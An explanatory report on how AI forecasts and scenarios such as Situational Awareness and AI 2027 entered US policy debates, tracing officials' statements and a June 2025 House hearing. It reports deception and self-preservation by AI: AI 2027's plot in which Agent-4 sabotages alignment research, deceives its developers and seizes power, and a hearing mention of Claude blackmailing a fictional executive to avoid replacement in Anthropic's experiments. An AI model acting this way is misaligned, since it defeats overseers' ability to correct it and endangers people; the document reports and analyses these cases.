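# How AI forecasts and scenario reports have been used in government debates on AI governance and international coordination

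## Forecasts, scenarios and the reports that reached governments

AI forecasts and scenario reports describe how artificial intelligence might develop over the coming years and what governments would have to deal with as it does. Since 2024, officials have read a few such reports from outside government while the United States, China and other countries were deciding how to regulate the most capable AI systems and whether to negotiate limits on them. The two best known are Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length essay by a former OpenAI employee, and *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, a story told in short dated episodes in which AI overtakes human ability within about three years. Governments risk legislating too slowly if they ignore such work, and planning for one vivid guess if they rely on it. To judge whether either has happened, we need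 to know who read the reports, how they used them, and whether the reports changed any decisions.

### Forecasts, exploratory scenarios and scenarios that recommend

A forecast states how likely an event is, or when it will happen, in a form that people can check later. For example, in April 2025 Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought there was a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do a wide range of tasks about as well as people, would exist by 2031. He gives the figure in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. A single 50% forecast is hard to score because neither outcome contradicts it, but a large set of them can be checked by whether about half come true. Some forecasts are also specific enough to check within months. *AI 2027* predicted in a footnote that by mid-2025 AI agents would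 score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks.

An exploratory scenario is a detailed account of one possible future, written to find out what might follow from certain assumptions. Its guiding question is "What can happen?", according to Aalto University teaching material that follows a 2006 typology by Börjeson and colleagues. A short example is the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). It starts from the world of "AI 2027", where one American company dominates, but assumes that two rivals trail the leader by only a month, and describes what could follow.

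Each exploratory scenario in a set may have a low probability. The textbook chapter *4.5 Scenario forecasting* makes this the main contrast with other forecasting methods, which aim at a likely outcome. A scenario becomes less probable with each uncertain step it adds. If it has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that events follow the whole scenario is about 11%.

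A scenario that recommends a policy starts with a future its authors want and works backward to the steps that would bring it about. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the UK Government Office for Science, calls this technique backcasting. "AI 2040: Plan A", which the group behind "AI 2027" released in July 2026, is a scenario of this kind. It recommends that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown", as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

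These differences determine what counts as a good objection. Events can refute a forecast, or at least count against it, but they cannot refute an exploratory scenario in the same way. It is more useful to object that a step in the scenario is implausible or that it omits a more important possibility. A critic of a scenario that recommends a policy can accept every technical assumption and still argue that the policy would not have the effects described, or that no government would adopt it.

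GO-Science also distinguishes forecasting models, which project past trends forward and assume that a system will keep working the same way, from "futures thinking", which allows for the system itself to change. It warns in its manual that forecasting models become unreliable over longer periods because they don't allow for such change. Its standard remedy is to write several scenarios, usually four, and test a policy against all of them. Neither of the two American reports does this. Aschenbrenner describes a single course of events, and "AI 2027" describes one that forks once near the end. Impressed and annoyed readers alike have therefore tended to treat each report as a prediction, whereas a government planner would regard it as one scenario among several.

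### Superintelligence and automated AI research

Both reports rely on two ideas, superintelligence and automated AI research. Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best humans at essentially every cognitive task, including science, programming, strategy and persuasion. It doesn't have to be conscious or have a robot body. Automated AI research, sometimes called recursive self-improvement, means AI systems developing better AI systems. Once they do a large share of that work, each improved system can speed up the development of the next, and progress that would have taken human researchers years might take months.

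*AI 2027* measures how much AI speeds up AI research with what it calls the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI help. It attributes only about half of AI progress to algorithms. The other half comes from more computing power, which automated researchers cannot produce at will, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress by about five times. The scenario also includes diminishing returns. At one point, 300,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher think at 50 times human speed, but algorithmic progress is only 50 times faster because the copies spend so much time waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. Readers who think the bottlenecks are tighter than this will expect a gradual transition that ordinary legislation could keep up with, while those who think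 the estimates are about right will expect most of the important decisions to fall within a year or so.

### "Situational Awareness" and the case for a state-led project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He later founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he has a financial interest in the subject. The essay, published on 4 June 2024, is 165 pages and about 50,000 words long, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

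Aschenbrenner extrapolates from past trends. He estimates that the computing power behind leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten) and that better algorithms add about another half. The combined gain is tenfold a year, or ten-thousandfold over four years. He also counts gains from "unhobbling", the changes that turn a chatbot into an agent able to carry out long tasks. He compares the ability of OpenAI's GPT-2 roughly to that of a preschooler, and that of GPT-4, released four years later, to that of a bright high-school student. Another jump of the same size, he argues, makes AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He argues that hundreds of millions of copies of such a system could then automate AI research and compress ten years of algorithmic progress into one year or less. At half an order of magnitude a year, ten years of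 progress is a factor of about 100,000.

The growth rates are measurable, but translating them into school grades is an analogy, and much of the conclusion depends on it. Within two months, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, that the claim of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

In *IV. The Project*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* addressed most directly to governments, Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running some form of AGI project, comparable to the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner gives several reasons why it should. One is that superintelligence would be a decisive military technology, likely to make the existing American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and a democracy does not leave such a technology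 under the sole command of a chief executive or a nonprofit board. Another, which Aschenbrenner thinks is sufficient by itself, is that private companies cannot keep Chinese intelligence from stealing their work, because that would take vetting, constant monitoring of staff and guarded sites that only a state can provide. A third is safety during a year of very rapid progress, when somebody would have to decide, on ambiguous data, whether to delay the next training run by three months while a rival caught up. Aschenbrenner argues that competing start-ups would decide badly and that ordinary regulation would arrive too late.

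Aschenbrenner expects the project to look more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than like nationalization. The leading laboratories would agree more or less voluntarily to merge, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. The essay proposes that close allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea pool resources, as Churchill and Roosevelt did for the bomb in the secret Quebec Agreement. Under an arrangement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a wider group, including non-democracies, would receive the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for giving up their own projects. The essay treats China throughout as the rival to beat, whereas "AI 2040: Plan A" recommends a negotiated US-China slowdown.

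Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim, that the state will step in whether anyone likes it or not, is "not normative, but descriptive." Yet the same chapter also recommends a government project, calling it the only sane option and saying that if it is inevitable, earlier is better. If the project is coming anyway, officials should prepare to run it well, but if it is a proposal, they should ask for alternatives, which the chapter says little about. The descriptive claim also has much weaker support than the technical one. It rests mainly on two precedents, the sudden American response to Covid in March 2020 and the slow start of the Manhattan Project, and Aschenbrenner admits to having no confidence that a government project would be competent. When Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reviewed the essay in May 2026, most of the technology and infrastructure predictions it examined had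 come true or were on course. The laboratories had not merged and Congress had not approved the trillions of dollars in predicted spending, though some of the deadlines were still a year or two away.

### How the authors of "AI 2027" worked

"AI 2027" appeared on 3 April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it readable.

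Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time. They drafted events from the time of writing to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next and drafted the following period until they reached an ending. They discarded the draft and started again several times. According to the foreword, they also drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are structured games in which participants play governments or companies and react to events. Separate research papers give the reasoning behind the assumptions about timelines, computing power, security and the goals that AI systems might acquire.

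This method exposes gaps, because an author who has to say what the President does in the week after a theft cannot just write that "geopolitical tensions may rise". But errors accumulate, as the authors acknowledge, because each period builds on the previous one. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended straight lines on charts of computing power and test scores. From 2027, the story depends on how strongly AI speeds up AI research, and they thought that year's progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they describe. They had no trend lines for the choices of presidents and party leaders and relied on the exercises and their own judgement, so the parts of most interest to a diplomat have the least evidence behind them.

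### What happens in the story

In *AI 2027*, the leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain. It concentrates on AI that is good at AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithmic progress is 50% faster than it would be without AI help. China, short of advanced chips, merges its laboratories into a national effort around a company called DeepCent. Progress then accelerates sharply, according to the scenario's milestones and the multipliers in its summary.

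| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work on AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for every cognitive task in AI research | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Research vastly better than the best human's | November 2027 | 250 |
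| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 |

In the scenario, governments become involved in February 2027, when OpenBrain shows its newest model to the National Security Council and the Defense Department, whose officials care most about its use in hacking. The President considers nationalizing the company but decides against it. Chinese agents then steal the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, by copying fragments from about 25 servers in under two hours. The White House places military and intelligence staff in OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which fail to do serious damage. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. Allies learn very little, including Britain, whose AI safety institute had an agreement to see models before deployment. OpenBrain keeps its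 best models in-house, so the British government doesn't see them.

By August in the scenario, American officials are drafting plans to seize rival companies' data centers and to bomb Chinese ones. A few diplomats outline an arms control treaty. China knows it is behind and wants a treaty, but it approaches the United States without success.

In September, researchers find signs that OpenBrain's latest system, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals other than the ones its developers tried to give it, and has been sabotaging the research that could expose this. A whistleblower takes their memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the administration sets up a joint committee of officials and executives to oversee the company. The story branches on the committee's decision whether to keep using Agent-4, which it must make while the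 evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is two months behind.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, which becomes a trusted adviser across the government. China's leader offers large concessions for a treaty to pause development, but the President refuses because America is winning. The two countries sign an agreement in 2029, but their AI systems have arranged it for their own purposes. In mid-2030, the AI system that results from the agreement kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

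*AI 2027* gives similar length to a "slowdown" ending, which begins with a 6–4 vote the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, confirms the deception, shuts down Agent-4 and builds weaker models whose reasoning people can read. To protect the company's lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to transfer most of the other American companies' computing power to OpenBrain. Its share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. Talks with China in December 2027 cover a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate but produce no agreement. In the scenario, engineers on both sides think verification could work, and the talks fail because of politics. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, a treaty follows that summer, and humans survive.

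The name "slowdown" is a little misleading, because the slowdown lasts a few months, one country carries it out alone, and it leaves a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials, including the President, in control of the most powerful technology in history. AI 2027 favors the choice to slow down over the choice to race, but it states that neither branch is a recommendation and rejects many of the decisions in both. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland say they are not trying to bring about a future by predicting it, and they hope the one they predict does not happen. Officials had to wait for later work to learn what the group would do.

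### Why the title says 2027

The year in the title was the single year the authors thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they put the chance of arrival at 50%, were later. Kokotajlo and Lifland say these ranged from 2028 to 2035 across the team.

The modal year and the median differ when a forecaster thinks that AGI might come soon but might also take much longer. For example, a forecaster might give 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, and spread the remaining 45% over later years. The modal year is 2027, but the median is 2029, because the cumulative probability is only 45% at the end of 2028 and passes 50% during 2029. Kokotajlo's own median in April 2025 was 2028, according to the AI Futures Project, so even the lead author thought it more likely than not that 2027 would end without AGI.

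The first edition of AI 2027 explained in a footnote that 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI to arrive. In November 2025 the team moved this explanation to the foreword to prevent misunderstandings, but the AI Futures Project complained that some news articles in January 2026 still implied the authors had been confident about 2027. They have revised their timelines several times since, most recently in August 2026. A politician who cites the report as a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2027 is misreading it.

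### Four levels of official engagement

People who say that one of these reports "influenced" a government may mean that an official read it, mentioned it, used it in deliberation, or made a different decision because of it. Each of these claims needs more evidence than the one before.

The best evidence that an official read a report is the official's own statement, preferably with some detail that only a reader would know. Other people's claims are weaker evidence. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode about "AI 2040: Plan A", list Vice President JD Vance among the readers of "AI 2027". That is a good lead, but a statement from Vance himself would settle it. Sending a copy to an office does not show that anyone there read it, and an official who read a report did not necessarily agree with it.

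A mention requires a transcript, recording or document in which an official names or quotes the report or its authors. Shared vocabulary is not enough, because a senator who talks about superintelligence and a race with China could have picked up those terms from a company executive, a newspaper or an aide. Officials may also mention a report only for rhetorical effect, or to attack it.

A report is used in deliberation when it plays a part in a choice between options. Evidence of this has to come from inside the process, such as a briefing paper that works through the scenario, a committee report that responds to its argument, or a participant's account of a tabletop exercise that officials played with a decision in mind. Governments keep most such papers confidential for years, so readers can conclude fairly little from a lack of this evidence.

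The last level, documented influence, requires a claim about what would have happened without the report. Someone has to identify the decision, establish what the official or agency intended beforehand, show that the report reached them in time, and find testimony or documents that connect the two. They also have to address rival explanations, because officials encounter new AI models, security incidents, lobbying and other publications in the same weeks. GO-Science has an interest in promoting the value of such work, but it concedes that proving its impact after the event "will be hard". Some of the benefit comes from officials quietly dropping bad ideas, which leaves few traces. GO-Science adds in its manual that impact comes much more from involving decision-makers throughout than from handing them a finished report. Most officials would have encountered "Situational Awareness" and "AI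 2027" as finished reports.

An episode that Aschenbrenner recounts shows why the decision has to be specific. Albert Einstein's 1939 letter about the atomic bomb led President Roosevelt's government to set up an advisory committee on uranium. The letter influenced that decision, but the decision was a small one, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant. The full-scale bomb program began only in December 1941, after a British report that the American committee had at first ignored. How much credit the letter deserves for that program is a separate question.

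A correct prediction is not evidence of influence either. If Washington sets up a state-led AGI project in 2028, Aschenbrenner will have been right, but he argues in "Situational Awareness" that national security would force the government to do so whether or not anyone had read the essay.

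## What officials and legislators have said on the record

Vice President JD Vance is the most senior official known to have read "AI 2027". In May 2025, he told Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, that he had read it. Douthat released the interview as a podcast episode, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). They discussed AI for only a few minutes, and nearly everything since written about Vance and "AI 2027" is based on that part of the interview.

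Douthat asked Vance how likely AI was to transform the economy during the administration's term, and how much he worried about the harm it might do. Douthat mentioned that the podcast's last guest had been making "prophecies of imminent AI-driven doom". That guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of "AI 2027". Douthat had interviewed him in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), published on 15 May.

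Vance was optimistic about jobs. He said people predicted in the 1970s that cash machines would put bank tellers out of work, but that there are more tellers today, doing somewhat different and more productive work. He expected truck drivers to fare similarly, and he agreed when Douthat called this a relatively slow pace of change. He worried more about teenagers coming to prefer chatbots to people, about no bank account being secure, and about AI-driven trouble in space disrupting communications. He then said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," and that he hadn't listened to the podcast.

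This is good evidence that Vance read the report. He volunteered the information, and Douthat's remark about his last guest leaves little doubt about which paper he meant. But Vance gave neither the title nor the author, so Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the report, slightly overstates the case in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* when he writes that Vance name-checked it. Vance also offered no detail that only a reader would know. His comments about jobs just beforehand are hard to reconcile with the scenario, in which AI surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task more than a year before his term ends, though he may have read it and disagreed.

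### Could the United States pause?

Douthat's last question about AI was whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, leaving aside "the ultimate Skynet scenario" of a machine uprising like the one in the *Terminator* films. Vance said he did not know. He explained that part of the arms race was the possibility that America would pause, the People's Republic of China would not, and Americans would find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He said the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on the changes AI would bring, and he hoped Pope Leo would. Catholic World Report (2025) also highlighted this hope in its account of the interview.

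People who favor a slowdown can read this answer as leaving room for one. Three months earlier, Vance had more or less dismissed the idea when he told an AI summit in Paris that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes that speech as typical of the administration's attitude at the time. In Rome, he treated a pause as a real option that had a problem. If the problem is that China might carry on, an agreement under which both countries verifiably stopped would solve it. "AI 2040: Plan A" later recommended roughly that kind of agreement.

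Vance also, in effect, refused a pause. He did not say that he would want one if China joined in, and he said nothing about talks, inspections or treaties. Douthat had asked about AI that nobody controls, but Vance answered by describing the danger of Chinese-controlled AI. An official who thinks the choice is between a pause and Chinese domination will almost always reject the pause. A reader of "AI 2027" could easily come to see the choice this way, since rivalry with China drives much of the plot.

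The second reading is better for a pause by America alone, because Vance gave a reason against it and none in favor. It is unclear whether he would have supported a joint pause, because Douthat did not ask what he would do if inspectors could confirm that China had stopped too. Vance's answer, "I don't know," probably described his position accurately.

The interview does not support the stronger claim, made in some accounts of "AI 2027", that Vance cited its warnings in conversations about international coordination. China came up only as a reason to doubt that a pause would work, and Vance did not propose coordinating with any government. The closest he came to describing an international conversation was saying that he had talked to the Pope "about this today", but he said this while explaining his worries about loneliness and about young people who no longer date, before he had mentioned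 the paper. Establishing the claim would require a record of Vance using the report with a foreign official.

A year later, Pope Leo took up the subject in his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, which contained many warnings about unrestrained AI. Vance praised it in May 2026, saying, "What I read of it sounds very profound" (NBC News, quoted in Political Wire, 2026). He added that moral principles stay the same while their application changes with the world. This was warmer than anything he had said about "AI 2027", but he did not commit to a policy in either remark.

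### White House advisers who rejected the forecasts

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until late March 2026. In an August 2025 post on X headed "A best case scenario for AI?", he wrote, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." He said they had predicted that the leading AI model would improve itself, leave its competitors far behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the leading models performed about equally well on tests, companies kept overtaking one another with each release, and models were developing different strengths, such as coding or mathematics. *David Sacks is correct* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduced his main points with approval.

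*Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports the rest of Sacks's argument. He counted five American companies competing at the frontier, which he thought would prevent any one of them from gaining unchecked power. He said that open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. He expected start-ups to build specialized products on top of the general models. He stressed how much the models still depended on people to give them context, prompt them heavily, check the output and repeat the process. He wrote that AI models were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives. He concluded that apocalyptic predictions of job losses were as overhyped as AGI.

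Part of what Sacks said is a fair criticism of "AI 2027", which assumes that one company will dominate American AI. The close competition he described is evidence against that assumption. But close competition does not by itself make the world safe, since several companies can each build systems they don't fully control.

His argument about timing is weaker. Sacks reasoned that companies could not keep overtaking one another if one of them had achieved a rapid take-off. That is plausible, but it shows only that no take-off had happened by August 2025, and "AI 2027" had placed the sharp acceleration in 2027. Sacks partly acknowledged this. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quoted him as writing, "The AI race is highly dynamic so this could change." He described the situation at the time as "Goldilocks", neither too hot nor too cold. This was a judgement about the summer of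 2025, and a government that used it to plan for 2027 would itself be forecasting that the situation would last.

Over the following months, Sacks talked less about take-off and more about the people who warned of it. He spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Roytburg (2025) summarized in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* as an alleged billion-dollar plot to turn the public against AI. Fortune (2026) reported that at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Sacks called the doomer mindset a "self-inflicted injury" in the race for AI dominance. Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, complained that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", according to Platformer. Both men publicly dismissed a broad group of warnings, but these remarks don't show whether either had worked through a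 particular report.

Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, reacted to "AI 2027" after Kokotajlo moved his expected date for AGI later. In Marcus's paraphrase, Krishnan was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods". If Marcus has this right, at least one White House adviser knew of the report, in addition to Vance. Krishnan's complaint is only partly fair. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had median forecasts later than 2027 from the start, though they did choose the title.

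Marcus went further, arguing that the United States had built its "entire national policy" on AI around the belief, unsupported by sound analysis, that AGI would arrive during Trump's second term. He also said that many of the talking points in "AI 2027" had resonated in Washington. But Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety testing on the first day of his new term, in January 2025, and signed an order to remove "barriers to American leadership" three days later. Vance spoke in Paris in February. "AI 2027" came out only in April, which is evidence against its having shaped the policy. The administration's chief AI adviser also thought that AGI was overhyped.

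Marcus's claim is more plausible if he means the general belief that AGI is near, because officials could have picked that up from many sources other than scenario reports. CSET, a Georgetown University research center on technology and security, quoted several in testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought AI smarter than almost all humans was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI during Trump's term, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected it in three to five years.

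### The House hearing of 25 June 2025

In June 2025, twelve weeks after "AI 2027" appeared, the House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) held a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The chairman, John Moolenaar, opened it by describing a new Cold War. The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defense think tank; Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now leads government affairs at the AI Policy Network; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The transcript covers 100 minutes (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025).

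In his opening statement, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the committee, showed images and videos, including ones of a paralyzed woman who could speak again with the help of AI, a therapy chatbot encouraging a teenager who wanted to get rid of his parents, and a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun. He then played a clip from "The Matrix", in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He told the committee that the army was a form of AGI, which he defined as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. He said the nightmare scenario "should be a wake-up call for Congress".

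The clip shows machines that have escaped human control. Krishnamoorthi then said that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI and would use it to watch and suppress Americans. Returning to the danger of losing control, he said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people know it is safe. He was therefore working on the AGI Safety Act, a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to humans.

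As he described it, the bill sets a goal but no way to check whether it has been met. In "AI 2027", the company's leaders would gladly obey such a law, but they cannot tell whether Agent-4 is aligned. A working statute would have to specify who tests a system, what counts as passing and what happens when the result is unclear. Laws about existing software are easier to write, and on the same day Krishnamoorthi and Moolenaar introduced a more specific bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, which would stop the federal government from using Chinese and Russian AI models.

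Beall gave the committee its most developed argument for planning around superintelligence. He said America was in two races with China. The first was for commercial dominance, an ordinary contest for economic, military and political advantage. He wanted the United States to win it by keeping chips from China, removing regulatory barriers and getting AI to soldiers and intelligence staff faster. The second was the race toward superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". He cited warnings from Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners that people might lose control of very advanced systems. In his written testimony, Beall (2025) called the country's situation an "existential challenge", but when he spoke he said "strategic challenge", perhaps because the committee deals with rivalry between states.

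Beall proposed that Congress set up a classified program to measure how likely AI systems are to escape control or be used as weapons. If very powerful and uncontrollable systems then seemed imminent, he said, the United States should consider a "narrow dialogue" with China about reducing the risk. The United States would still compete with China over trade and military power and object to forced labor, so a politician could support the dialogue and remain tough on China. He said there might also be room to discuss guardrails on superintelligence if the two countries could work out how to verify each other's conduct.

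Beall admitted that nobody knows when AGI might arrive, which weakens the claim that it is imminent. He warned that when something is changing exponentially, governments act either too early or too late. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, pressed him for a red line that America could not allow China to cross. Beall answered that the danger starts when an AGI-level system can build its own successors, and that the government has to be involved in testing by then. Officials could in principle look for that capability, and the scenarios in "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027" both depend on it. Moran agreed that it was a critical red line, then said that America had to win the race. He had asked about a limit for China, but the threshold Beall described would be dangerous whoever crossed it.

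Mahnken objected to this kind of planning because he thought it was difficult, if not impossible, to predict how AI would develop. When Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked which norms an international agreement "like the Geneva conventions" should contain, Mahnken said that this uncertainty left the world very far from such an agreement. He worried more that Americans would hamper themselves by dwelling on everything that might go wrong, and he suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk. He offered no evidence for that suspicion. It matters a great deal to Beall's proposal, because a dialogue needs a partner who also sees some danger.

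#### A forecast used in an argument

Clark believed that companies could build "a country of geniuses in a data center", his company's phrase for very powerful AI, by late 2026 or early 2027. He repeated this timeline several times. When Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked how soon the country needed agreed safety tests, Clark said ideally within a year, because powerful AI would arrive soon afterwards.

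The date also came up in the debate over a moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress was about to vote on. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked the witnesses about the moratorium. Clark, who wanted a federal framework, told Moulton that there was very little time to act and that, without such a framework, the country should keep the option of acting at the state level. Moulton replied that he hoped this would inform his colleagues' votes at the end of the week.

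This is the hearing's clearest case of a forecast being used in an argument over which option to choose, the third of the four levels. But the forecast came from Clark, an AI company executive testifying in person, rather than from a scenario report, and Moulton already opposed stripping the states of their power to regulate. Marcus called "AI 2027" practically marketing material for OpenAI and Anthropic, because investors pay for the belief that AGI is close. That suspicion applies more directly to Clark, though he used his forecast to ask for government testing and tighter controls on chip exports, and someone promoting an AI company would not obviously want government testing.

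#### Which sources the speakers named

Nobody in the spoken proceedings named "Situational Awareness", "AI 2027" or any of their authors, but speakers did cite other sources. Beall cited a study by two think tanks estimating that 100,000 advanced chips had been smuggled into China in a year. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, cited a Politico analysis of clean-energy projects, and Khanna mentioned the economist Daron Acemoglu's work on taxes and automation. Several members asked about Anthropic's experiments in which its model Claude had tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry. Clark said no, because companies publish such research, but he then confirmed that hidden behavior in a model is very hard to find, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

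Some of the language resembles the reports, though legislators could have picked up the ideas from many people. Torres said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century, and that America should pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, which is close to Aschenbrenner's position. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a loss of control in any country, including America, could produce an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to contend with. That is roughly the plot of the "race" ending. But Tokuda credited Beall's testimony for her concern about superintelligence, and Beall referred to a "San Francisco consensus", a view widely held in the industry, that advanced AI might come early.

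*Washington is waking up to AGI*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, praised the members for showing "a level of situational awareness" that would have been unthinkable months before. The writer may have been alluding to the title of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, but the phrase is also a common one, so shared vocabulary is weak evidence of influence.

The hearing therefore does not reach the first level of engagement with either report, let alone influence. It was still unusual. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, called it the most "AGI-serious" discussion that Congress had ever held. thezvi quoted him in the blog post *Congress Asks Better Questions*, but also complained there about the obsession with beating China. Wildeford's description fits the exchanges with Dunn, Moran, Tokuda and Torres. It fits the rest of the hearing less well, because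 the fourteen members who asked questions spent much of their time on chips, electricity, jobs, disinformation and espionage.

Members raised a similar mixture of concerns at a House subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026. Newsday carried a report that the discussion "took a turn toward the existential", but members also feared problems that are vivid without a scenario because constituents already have them. These included federal workers typing sensitive data into chatbots and people using AI to make pornography of others without consent.

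### The call for a "Manhattan Project-like" program

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission brought the atomic bomb program into the debate in Congress before Torres did. In its November 2024 annual report, the commission, a bipartisan body that Congress created to study the security implications of trade with China, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" program to acquire AGI. The commissioners advise Congress and cannot spend money themselves, so the recommendation was an official position but not a government decision.

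The commission's recommendation came five months after Aschenbrenner made the same comparison to the Manhattan Project in "Situational Awareness". The strong resemblance makes influence plausible but doesn't establish it. The Manhattan Project is the obvious comparison for any American who wants a large, urgent state program in a new technology, and at the June hearing both Torres and Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, used it without crediting anybody. Establishing influence would require a citation in the commission's report, a draft showing that the idea was added after June 2024, or a commissioner's account of where it came from. Without one of these, the evidence of influence is weaker than if a commissioner had mentioned the essay, although the commissioners' request was closer to the essay's proposal than anything else in this record.

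The Manhattan Project comparison can also hide disagreement, because people who endorse it may want anything from more power stations to a secret laboratory. Torres asked Clark whether it was the right way to think about the competition with China. Clark said that it was partly misleading, because private companies had created frontier AI, whereas the government had started the bomb program. He wanted to follow the precedent in giving priority to essential resources, which for AI meant power and computing capacity on American soil. Aschenbrenner had argued for much more, including merging the leading laboratories under state direction.

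### What officials said in private

Beall told the committee that in 2018 he watched Xi Jinping's New Year's address from his office in the Pentagon and noticed "The Master Algorithm", a popular book on machine learning by Pedro Domingos, on the shelf behind Xi. He took it as a very clear sign that the leadership in Beijing was serious about AI. He may have been right, but a book on display during a televised speech is there because the speaker or his staff wanted the audience to see it. Vice President Vance's podcast remark about having read a paper has some of the same weakness as evidence. He had no obvious reason to invent this, but he was speaking to an interviewer who had just devoted an episode to the paper's author.

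Much of the government's work on AI policy can happen out of public view, and spring 2026 is an example. In April, Anthropic gave a small number of companies access to Mythos, a model so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that the government saw it as a national security risk. Officials who had mocked the idea of reviewing models before release began to discuss it. According to Platformer, the administration considered an executive order to create a working group on AI oversight, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to their models. The officials who described the draft order to the *New York Times* spoke anonymously.

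Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among those who wanted to move faster. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that he had privately expressed alarm at the slow progress and thought a senior White House cyber official was acting too slowly. A researcher who collected only public statements would have missed this and might have assumed that Sacks spoke for the whole administration.

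Sacks had already left his post when he telephoned in May to object to the order, which Trump was about to sign. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that build advanced AI, made similar calls, and Trump did not sign. Fortune (2026), which gave this account, credited Sacks with derailing the signing.

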